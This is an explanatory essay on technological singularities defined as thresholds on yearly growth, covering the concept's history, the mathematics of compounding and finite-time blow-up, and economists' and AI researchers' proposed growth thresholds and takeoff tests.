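# Technological singularities as growth thresholds, and the claim that society cannot go back

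## The two claims behind the word singularity, and the arithmetic of yearly growth

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that human life becomes different in kind. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and writers have since applied it to several different events, such as the arrival of machines smarter than people or the moment when forecasting stops working. One version places the singularity where yearly growth in output or technology passes a chosen rate, and claims that society has then changed permanently.

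That version joins two claims. The growth claim is that the yearly rate will pass the chosen threshold. The irreversibility claim is that society then cannot return to its earlier state, or that returning would be prohibitively difficult. Neither follows from the other, so someone who shows that growth will be fast still has to show that its effects will last. A mining boom could raise a small country's output by a third in one year and leave its laws and habits much as they were, or change them only until the ore ran out. A people can also irreversibly lose the last fluent speaker of its language during a century when its output barely changes.

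### Four founding statements

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For instance, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early electronic computers, is the first person known to have applied the word to history. The evidence is a single sentence in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of a friend of twenty-five years. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. This acceleration seemed to be approaching a singularity in history beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

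Ulam's sentence is more guarded than its later fame suggests. He says only that a singularity appears to be approaching. He gives no rate of growth and does not mention thinking machines, though the same obituary describes von Neumann's work on computers and automata. His paraphrase also leaves open whether the change would be permanent, since human affairs that could not continue might later resume.

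In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to explain how people can keep it under control.

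Good does not say how long each machine would take to design the next. The paper also gives no economic growth rate, but it suggests that the machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth an earlier estimate had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good adds that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because it might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant.

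Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and called its arrival a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He emphasized the limits of prediction, reporting that science-fiction writers who extrapolated diligently had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge's singularity requires minds more intelligent than today's people, but they need not be machines. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might become intimately joined to their computers, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

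Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and progress without it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, an economy growing at 30% or even 100% a year would not qualify unless something more intelligent than people was driving the growth.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the pace of change central again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil (2006), in the magazine article *Reinventing humanity*, replaced "transformed" with "altered" but kept "irreversibly". The definition combines a claim about growth with a claim that society cannot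 go back, but it includes no figure for growth and no account of what would prevent a reversal. Kurzweil expects growth rates to look vertical before the middle of this century while remaining finite. He allows that the apparent rupture depends on the observer, since it is how events would look to people who had not enhanced their own biology.

Kurzweil cites von Neumann as a forerunner, but the quotation in the chapter omits the words about changes in the mode of human life and keeps only those about the progress of technology. Kurzweil then takes "ever-accelerating" to mean exponential (multiplying by a constant in each period), although Ulam's sentence contains no such mathematics.

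The word has kept gaining meanings, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine, some of which conflict. In one, the singularity is the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. In another, progress becomes infinite in finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg complains that writers conflate events that are likely, but not certain, to happen in parallel, and that even Vinge's essay uses several senses at once. Irreversibility is not among the nine headings. The nearest is "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation, but physical phase transitions can be reversed, as when melted ice refreezes.

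None of the four founding statements contains a percentage. Von Neumann and Kurzweil focus on the pace of change, while Vinge treats it as a consequence of superhuman intelligence and Good only implies it with the word "explosion". Only Kurzweil says explicitly that the change is irreversible, though Vinge comes close by announcing the end of the human era. Good and Vinge both require minds that surpass ours, but von Neumann's remark does not. Kurzweil's one-sentence definition does not strictly require them either, although in the same chapter he predicts that nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. Any threshold on yearly growth has to come from elsewhere, and judging whether it is high or low requires the arithmetic.

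### Compounding and doubling time

Year-on-year growth is the percentage by which a quantity exceeds its level one year earlier. An economy that produces 100 units this year and 103 next year has grown by 3%. If it grows by 3% again, the new gain is 3% of 103, or 3.09 units, because the earlier gain has joined the base. That is compounding. After *t* years at a rate *g*, written as a fraction, a quantity that began at *Y*₀ stands at

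$$Y_t = Y_0(1+g)^t$$

The doubling time *T* is the number of years after which the multiplier equals 2. Setting (1 + *g*) to the power *T* equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 3%, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or a little over 23 years. Because ln(1 + *g*) is close to *g* when *g* is small, many people divide 70 by the percentage instead, which also gives about 23. This shortcut fails at high rates. At 100% it gives 0.7 years, but a quantity growing 100% a year doubles in one year.

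| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 70 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | about 790 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 | about 17,700 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | about 95 million |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | about 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Over a 70-year lifetime, an economy growing 3% a year doubles three times and ends about eight times as large. At 30% a year, it grows eightfold in less than eight years, and over the full 70 years it doubles 26 times and ends about 95 million times as large. That last figure is arithmetic, not a forecast, since shortages of energy, land or anything else could stop the growth long before then.

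A lasting rise in the growth rate eventually matters more than a single invention, even a very large one. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One gains an invention that multiplies its output tenfold overnight, then keeps growing at 3% a year. The other has no such invention but grows at 30% a year, and it overtakes the first in just under ten years. If the invention had multiplied output a thousandfold, catching up would have taken about thirty years. The invention raises output once, whereas the higher growth rate adds to its effect every year. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the rate, because a growth rate only summarises what people invent, build and copy, and sustaining 30% a year would itself take a great many inventions.

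A definition based on passing a growth rate also needs to specify how long that rate must last. One year at 30% produces about as much growth as nine years at 3%. If growth then falls back to 3%, the economy is only about eight years ahead of where it would have been.

Compounding also explains Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will contain about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He holds that the pace of technical change doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2000 pace, the next at four times, and so on, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress. Doubling every decade takes a yearly increase of only about 7%. The premise that someone can measure a "pace of change" at all, and has found it doubling every decade, needs scrutiny because a century of compounding magnifies any error in the rate.

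The same chapter illustrates exponential growth with a lake where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the surface when the owner leaves on holiday. A few weeks later, after seven doublings have multiplied them by 128, they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The story illustrates well how little warning exponential growth can give. But the growth rate never changes, and the lasting damage comes from how much of the lake the pads cover. The fish would presumably die even if each doubling took a year. Fast growth matters because it takes away the owner's chance to act before then. This does link fast growth to irreversible change, but more loosely than the definition by threshold supposes.

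It also matters what is growing. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten discusses Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. That is growth of 60% a year, and Felten reckons that it held for roughly fifty years, which gives 33 doublings, or a gain of about ten-billion-fold. If a singularity were the point at which some technology grows by more than 30% a year, computing would have passed it decades ago, while economies kept growing by a few percent a year. The threshold has to apply to something broad, such as gross world product (the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year), or it will include events that hardly anyone would call a singularity.

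Moore's law at 60% a year and a savings account at 1% are both exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, so each has a fixed doubling time. An exponential curve has no special point. The "knee" after which Kurzweil says the trend turns explosive is an effect of how the curve is drawn, and it moves when the vertical axis is stretched. Kevin Kenny, commenting on the Princeton CITP post, observed that an exponential looks the same from every point along it.

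This makes the word "accelerating" ambiguous. At a steady 3%, an economy of 100 units adds 3 units in its first year and 23 in its seventieth. Its growth speeds up in absolute terms, but the percentage rate stays at 3% and never reaches 10% a year, let alone 30%. An economy that starts at 3% can cross a higher threshold only if the percentage rate itself rises. On some curves, it rises so steeply that the equation gives an infinite value at a definite date.

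## Which growth curves reach infinity and which do not

The simplest equation in which a percentage growth rate can rise ties the speed of growth to a power of the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is the growing quantity, such as output, technology or AI capability, and *dA/dt* is its rate of increase. The constant *k* scales that rate, and *r* sets how strongly *A* feeds back on its own growth. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA*^(*r*−1).

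When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls as *A* grows. At *r* = 0, *A* gains the same amount every year, and at *r* = ½ it eventually grows roughly as the square of time. Both curves rise forever, but any growing exponential eventually overtakes them. When *r* equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the rate rises as *A* grows. This is hyperbolic growth, and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

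The case *r* = 2 is short enough to solve by hand. Let *A* start at 1 and let *k* be 0.03, so that growth begins at 3% a year. Putting everything that contains *A* on one side and integrating gives

$$\frac{dA}{A^2} = 0.03\,dt, \qquad 1-\frac{1}{A} = 0.03t, \qquad A = \frac{1}{1-0.03t}$$

The denominator reaches zero when *t* is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. The growth rate is always one divided by the number of years left until then, so the quantity grows at 10% a year with ten years left, 30% with three and a third, and 100% with one. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

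For any *r* above 1, the blow-up date is 1/((*r* − 1)*g*), where *g* is the starting growth rate. In each row below, the starting size is 1 and the starting growth rate is 3% a year.

| *r* | Size after 15 years | Growth rate by then | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 2.1% | never |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.4% | never |
| 1 | 1.57 | 3.0% | never |
| 1.5 | 1.66 | 3.9% | 66.7 years |
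| 2 | 1.82 | 5.5% | 33.3 years |
| 3 | 3.16 | 30% | 16.7 years |

After 15 years, the curve with *r* = 1.5 is only 6% higher than the exponential, although it will reach infinity in another half-century and the exponential never will. If *A* is as hard to measure as technology, measurement error could easily hide that gap. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes the related complaint that smooth equations of this kind give a blow-up date without indicating how uncertain it is, or how early an observer could tell the acceleration from steady exponential growth.

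An exponent above 1 requires increasing returns, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how AI research might supply them. Let *A* be the computing efficiency of AI systems that do research. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, and those researchers work on raising *A* further. This loop weakens because researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas become harder to find. If λ (at most 1) represents the effect of extra researchers and β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the exponent is *r* = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which can be determined only by measurement.

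Felten's case against the singularity is based largely on the exponential row of the table. A literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, and in the Princeton CITP post Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. In a second CITP post, Felten argued that growth at a constant rate does not produce an explosion either. Even half a century of Moore's law did not change the nature of human existence, because turning computing into things people value, such as health, has sharply diminishing returns.

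The mathematics here is right, but Felten's further claim that virtually nothing grows super-exponentially is more doubtful. Paul Christiano, commenting on the first post, objected that the population growth rate had risen over history from 0.001% to 1% a year.

### The test for infinity

Powers of *A* are only one family of feedback. In general the speed of growth can be any function of the level, *dA/dt* = *f*(*A*). At level *A*, a small gain *dA* takes *dA*/*f*(*A*) years, so the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity takes

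$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral converges, its value is the blow-up date. If it grows without limit, *A* never reaches infinity. The function *f* must also stay positive as *A* rises, or growth will stall. W. F. Osgood established this test in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014). The test depends on the whole course of *f*, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether *A* will reach infinity. Strong feedback at a higher level can make up for weak feedback at a lower one.

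For powers of *A*, the integral converges exactly when *r* is above 1, so every super-exponential curve in that family has a singularity. Other functions break the link. Take

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

If *dA/dt* = *A* log *A*, then *u* = log *A* satisfies *du/dt* = *u*. So log *A* grows exponentially, and *A* grows doubly exponentially, eventually overtaking every ordinary exponential. The integral of 1/(*A* log *A*) gives the time this growth takes. It equals log log *A*, which rises very slowly, reaching only 5.4 when *A* is 10^100, but has no upper limit, so *A* never reaches infinity in finite time.

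A slower version of this equation, with *k* = 0.03 and units in which log *A* begins at 1, starts with growth of 3% a year. Its growth rate passes 10% after about 40 years, 30% after 77 and 100% after 117. The rate eventually passes any threshold, but *A* is finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over unlimited time, and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time.

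Kurzweil preferred the doubly exponential form. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify raising knowledge to a power above 1 and suggested the value of a network as a better guide. The value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, so the total value grows as *n* log *n*. Ord also quotes Kurzweil doubting that anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

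The preference for doubly exponential growth rests on a fragile assumption. Sandberg points out that an earlier model of Kurzweil's becomes doubly exponential because it assumes that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If greater knowledge also increased those resources, the equations would reach infinity in finite time.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had found the same threshold by starting with faster growth. Moravec first assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge, and that computers and people together produce new knowledge. This led to a singularity, but the assumption about speed looked too optimistic, so Moravec kept weakening it. The singularity remained when computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but when computing power grew only in proportion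 to knowledge, the result was ordinary exponential growth.

Very small differences in the growth rate separate those two cases. If *A* grows at a rate of *A* log *A*, it does not reach infinity in finite time. The same is true of *A* log *A* log log *A* and longer products of the same kind. But raising the last factor of any of these to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity. Ord concedes that this leaves a narrow range of growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, at least while improvement is treated as continuous.

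### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that doubling the speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord gives this as a simple version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning theory.

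Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked with a slower series of events. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, Solomonoff reasoned, the doubling time would fall to two years. Let *c* be the size of the whole community, with the human part counted as 1, let *x* be the computing power per dollar, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

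$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = 0.1733\,c$$

The constant 0.1733 is (ln 2)/4, which gives the four-year doubling when *c* stays at 1. Combining the two equations makes the growth of *c* depend on *c*², so this is the case *r* = 2 with some extra terms.

At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff calculated that growth would reach infinity in 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by about 17 years but doesn't prevent it, because the squared term eventually dominates at any budget.

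Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and these equations relied on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required a succession of radically new technologies. But he thought the effective research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold over those 11 years.

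### When each round of improvement takes time

Each doubling in the four-year series increases computing speed and shortens the wait for the next doubling. A differential equation cannot separate these two effects because it treats improvement as continuous. In the August 2026 paper, Ord separates them and finds that the outcome depends almost entirely on the wait.

Each round of a feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the howl gets louder in steps too short to notice, each lasting about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. A round of AI improvement can take months if it means training a new model, or decades if it means inventing a new way to make chips.

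Let *Aₙ* be the capability after *n* rounds and *Tₙ* the time that round *n* takes. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n), \qquad t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

The first equation gives the height of each step and the second gives the date on which round *n* ends. Capability at any moment is whatever the last completed round produced, so the graph is a staircase whose steps may vary in both height and width. This is a time-embedded difference equation. Ord's theorem is that *A* has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

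- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many parts.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

Capability *A* starts at a finite level, and each round adds a finite amount, so it is still finite after any particular round, however steep *f* may be. It can exceed every finite level before some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before that date, which requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite total. The gains must also add up to infinity. Gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, for example, never add up to more than 1. If both conditions hold, *A* passes every finite level by the time the total length of the rounds has elapsed.

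Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. There is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, is infinite. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds 1/*n* to capability. The first million rounds add only about 14, but the process still reaches infinity after about 101 years.

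The same effect can occur when computers solve equations. In *Adapting the time-step to recover the asymptotic behavior in a blow-up problem*, each step of the calculation adds a roughly fixed amount, but the solution still becomes infinite in finite time because the time steps shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

Generation time is different from doubling time. If a one-year round multiplies capability by 1,024, the average doubling time is a tenth of a year, but the improved system starts work on its successor only once a year. If the multiplier grows without limit from round to round, the doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at one year. Growth is then super-exponential, but there is no singularity. Felten's condition, a doubling time that shrinks to zero, is therefore necessary for a singularity but not sufficient.

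A fixed delay in a continuous equation has the same effect as fixed steps. If today's speed of growth depends on the level *T* years ago, and *T* never changes, *A* stays finite at every date. This requires all of the feedback to be delayed by at least some fixed amount. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, showed that growth can still reach infinity in finite time when the feedback comes from an average of all past levels, with older ones counting for less. Such an average includes the very recent past, so part of the feedback arrives with almost no delay.

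This matters for AI, where some loops are very short. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the surrounding software that governs how it uses tools and checks its work. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same, so that the slow loops determine the pace of improvement. This is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the theorem. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) comes to a similar view from a different model, in which the delay itself becomes the limit as research speeds up.

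### What yearly compounding rules out

Growth compounded once a year is the simplest example of growth with a fixed generation time. It can never produce a mathematical singularity, because only finitely many years come before any date. This holds even when *r* = 2, where the yearly rule is *Aₙ*₊₁ = *Aₙ* + 0.03*Aₙ*², with the same start at 1 and the same 3%.

| Year | Continuous curve | Yearly steps | Growth over the past year, in yearly steps |
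|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 6.6% |
| 30 | 10.0 | 6.49 | 17% |
| 33 | 100 | 12.3 | 29% |
| 34 | no value | 16.9 | 37% |
| 37 | no value | 105 | 134% |
| 40 | no value | about 1.1 million | about 18,000% |

For twenty years the two versions are hard to tell apart. The continuous curve reaches infinity four months into the thirty-fourth year. The stepwise version first exceeds 30% growth that year and later produces numbers no economy could match, about 37 billion in year 41 and 4 × 10¹⁹ in year 42, but they are all finite. Monthly or daily steps would follow the continuous curve for longer and still stay finite.

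Real statistics have the same property, because a year-on-year figure compares one finite level of output with another. It may be enormous but cannot be infinite. Rising growth rates also do not show that output will become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of growth at 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on, which can continue forever without a singularity. Anyone who defines a singularity by yearly growth must therefore choose a threshold rate, since the mathematics does not determine one.

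### Infinities that come from the measure

Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. Its accuracy rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after ten years. An engineer might instead record the average number of tasks between failures, a version of the standard measure called mean time between failures. That number starts at 10, reaches 100 after nine years and is infinite after ten. After *t* years it is 100/(10 − *t*), the same hyperbola as the case *r* = 2, even though accuracy rises by the same one percentage point every year.

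Ord, who contrasts these two measures, borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contain an infinity at its edge, which physicists took decades to establish was due to the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates. The infinity in the time between failures is like the one at the edge, since it disappears when someone plots percentages instead.

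Ord applies the warning to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR. It expresses AI ability as the length of task that a system can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Taking logarithms does not remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But it can make exponential growth look linear, which weakens one of Felten's arguments. In the second Princeton CITP post, Felten observed that chess programs had gained Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, in a nearly straight line since the 1980s, while computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially. He argued that if designing better machines is like chess, intelligence will rise only a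 little faster than linearly. But an Elo rating is itself the logarithm of a strength score, and the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord notes that chess programs have improved exponentially when measured by that score. Felten may still be right that machine design has steeply diminishing returns, but the linear rise in Elo ratings is poor evidence for it.

The choice of scale matters even more for a threshold. When a program goes from 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, its rating rises by 5%. Its odds against its old self are 64 to 36, so its strength on the underlying scale rises by 78%. If the threshold is 30% growth in "technology" in a year, an improvement of this size within a year would meet it on the underlying scale but not on the Elo scale.

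Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time also depends on whose clock measures it. In the four-year series, a researcher running on the accelerating machines would experience every doubling as two years of work, and so would see steady exponential growth with no end. Only clocks outside the machines would show infinitely many doublings in four years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly distinguishes insiders from outsiders, and doubts that outsiders would ever witness a true singularity, since events would soon pass beyond their comprehension.

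### Where the equations stop working

An equation that reaches infinity can still describe growth well for most of its course. Suppose the continuous *r* = 2 curve is accurate until *A* is 1,000 times its starting level, when some physical limit intervenes. The equation would have been accurate for more than 33 years and failed only 12 days before its blow-up date. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, whose infinities mark the limits of their use but do not discredit them elsewhere. Some economists choose their equations for knowledge to exclude infinite growth. Sandberg objects that this requires a simplified model to hold for all time, when it needs to hold only over the range being studied.

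A minimum generation time is likely to spoil the fit sooner than a distant ceiling would. In the yearly-step table, the gap is already wide at year 30, when *A* is still below 10. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round will multiply capability by a constant factor while the rounds shorten towards some minimum. Growth would then speed up for a while before settling into a faster exponential. Such a lasting change can cross a high threshold even though the curve never reaches infinity. For example, a process that grows 3% a year would grow 34% a year if it ran ten times as fast.

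Eventually a ceiling would flatten the curve. The standard way to add one to exponential growth is the logistic equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

While *A* is far below the ceiling *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When *A* reaches half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of *k*, and the yearly gain, which had been rising, starts to shrink. Growth slows toward zero as *A* nears *K*. The curve is S-shaped. As Kevin Kenny remarked in a comment on the first Princeton CITP post, its bend is almost impossible to predict until it is very close.

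A ceiling also makes hyperbolic growth level off, and the ceiling's height sets the maximum growth rate. With the factor (1 − *A*/*K*) added, the *r* = 2 equation has a percentage growth rate of 0.03*A*(1 − *A*/*K*), which peaks when *A* is half of *K*. Growth peaks at 750% a year if the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, and at 75% if it is 100 times. If the ceiling is less than 40 times the starting level, growth never reaches 30% a year, even though the equation without a ceiling reaches infinity in 33 years.

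## Definitions that set a threshold on yearly growth

A steady exponential supplies no threshold of its own, and two lines of algebra show why. If output starts at *Y*₀ and grows at a constant rate *g*, compounded continuously, then for any delay of *s* years

$$Y(t) = Y_0e^{gt}$$

$$Y(t+s) = Y_0e^{g(t+s)} = e^{gs}\,Y(t)$$

Shifting an exponential curve by *s* years is the same as multiplying it by a constant, and rescaling the vertical axis cancels that constant. So if the curve had a "knee" at one date, it would have one at every date.

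People still see a knee in the curve, but its position depends on the dates the chart covers. On a square chart of the last *W* years, with zero at the bottom and today's output at the top, a curve growing at rate *g* reaches a slope of 45 degrees ln(*gW*)/*g* years before the right-hand edge. For steady 3% growth on a 200-year chart, that is about 60 years, so the knee would appear near 1840 on a chart drawn in 1900 and near 1940 on one drawn in 2000. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection to Kurzweil in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that the near-vertical part appears wherever the chart ends.

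Kurzweil (2006, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*) conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that the level reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled yearly from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled yearly from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the consequences were far greater. The growth rate was 100% a year both times, but the network had become larger relative to the number of people who might use it. The example therefore supports a threshold on the level reached rather than on the growth rate.

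The physicist Theodore Modis instead defines the knee relative to a ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that exponential growth is always the early part of an S-curve, and places the point of serious social impact at 7% to 13% of the final level. Growth from that point would be at most fourteenfold. But nobody knows a ceiling in advance. In 2005 Modis expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years, though he allowed that it would rise again later. More than half the world's people are now online.

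A threshold on the growth rate also needs to be compared with something outside the growth curve. One candidate is a human lifetime. At 3% a year, output grows about eightfold in 70 years. The same growth takes ten years at 23% a year and five years at 51%. Another candidate is the time institutions need to adapt. If a country takes ten years to plan and approve a power station, its economy becomes a third larger in that time at 3% growth, but 14 times larger at 30%.

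Most writers on AI set the threshold at a multiple of past growth, usually ten times. On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), the researcher Tamay Besiroglu compared a tenfold increase in the growth rate of frontier economies, the most technologically advanced ones, with the acceleration that the Industrial Revolution brought. This comparison makes ten a reasonable choice but doesn't rule out nine or eleven.

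### The proposals and their numbers

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, set one of the highest thresholds. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he describes the singularity as a shift, over about a decade, from world economic growth of roughly 5% a year to between 70% and 100%. He chose the economy as his measure because smarter people and machines both make a difference by getting things done faster or more cheaply. A local improvement does not count if it barely affects the economy as a whole.

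Hall derives the rate from the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. Since the second factor is roughly a quarter of the first, Hall guesses that the next will be a quarter of 60, or 15. This would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to one. The result depends heavily on the starting growth rate. At 3% growth, the economy doubles every 23 years, and a fifteenfold speed-up gives 56% a year, below Hall's range.

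Two lower thresholds came from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In a 2021 report for the foundation, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Davidson reports that a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, uses "transformative AI" for AI that raises growth in gross world product to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

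In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo quotes a different wording from Cotra, which defines transformative AI as software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI system could meet this definition while laws and habits held growth at 3%, so growth statistics alone cannot show whether transformative AI has arrived.

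The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, placed the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. The figure comes from a simulation in which the labour force is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year and machines readily substitute for people. Growth keeps rising in this model, and the acceleration becomes obvious at roughly 20%. Hall, by contrast, expects the economy to settle at a new, faster rate. Growth of 20% could therefore be an early stage of the acceleration Nordhaus describes but still fall short of the rate Hall expects.

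Some writers take their threshold from the growth of computing, but "as fast as Moore's law" is too vague to serve as a threshold because they disagree about how fast that is. Hall equates the pace of Moore's law with 70–100% a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts it at 20–30% and suggests that output growth could rise towards that pace. Felten's doubling every 18 months works out at about 60% a year. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, such as the speed of a chip, the price of a calculation or the total stock of computers.

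Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog Next Big Future, grades singularities by "levels". Wang counts extra doublings over a baseline of one every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8% a year. If output rises from *Y*₀ to *Y*_T in *T* years, the number of extra doublings is

$$\log_2\frac{Y_T}{Y_0}-\frac{T}{25}$$

Growth of 30% a year for 25 years gives about nine and a half doublings, of which eight and a half are extra. Counting extra doublings requires a time limit, because even 4% yearly growth adds one every 60 years. Using levels avoids having to defend a sharp line between 29% and 31%.

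In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for whether AI "takeoff" is slow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano counts it as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise a sudden one-year doubling could count as slow takeoff, since output would also double over the four years containing it.

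In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling that took *n* years when no earlier doubling had taken 4*n* years or less. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period with very sparse records.

Gradual progress in AI can fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff, according to the blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, because AI may be a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. In a simple example from a reply to the post, AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, and human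 output had grown a little, so the economy had already doubled and takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only a third of human output. The economy would have grown by little more than a third to a half over the previous four years, so takeoff would count as fast.

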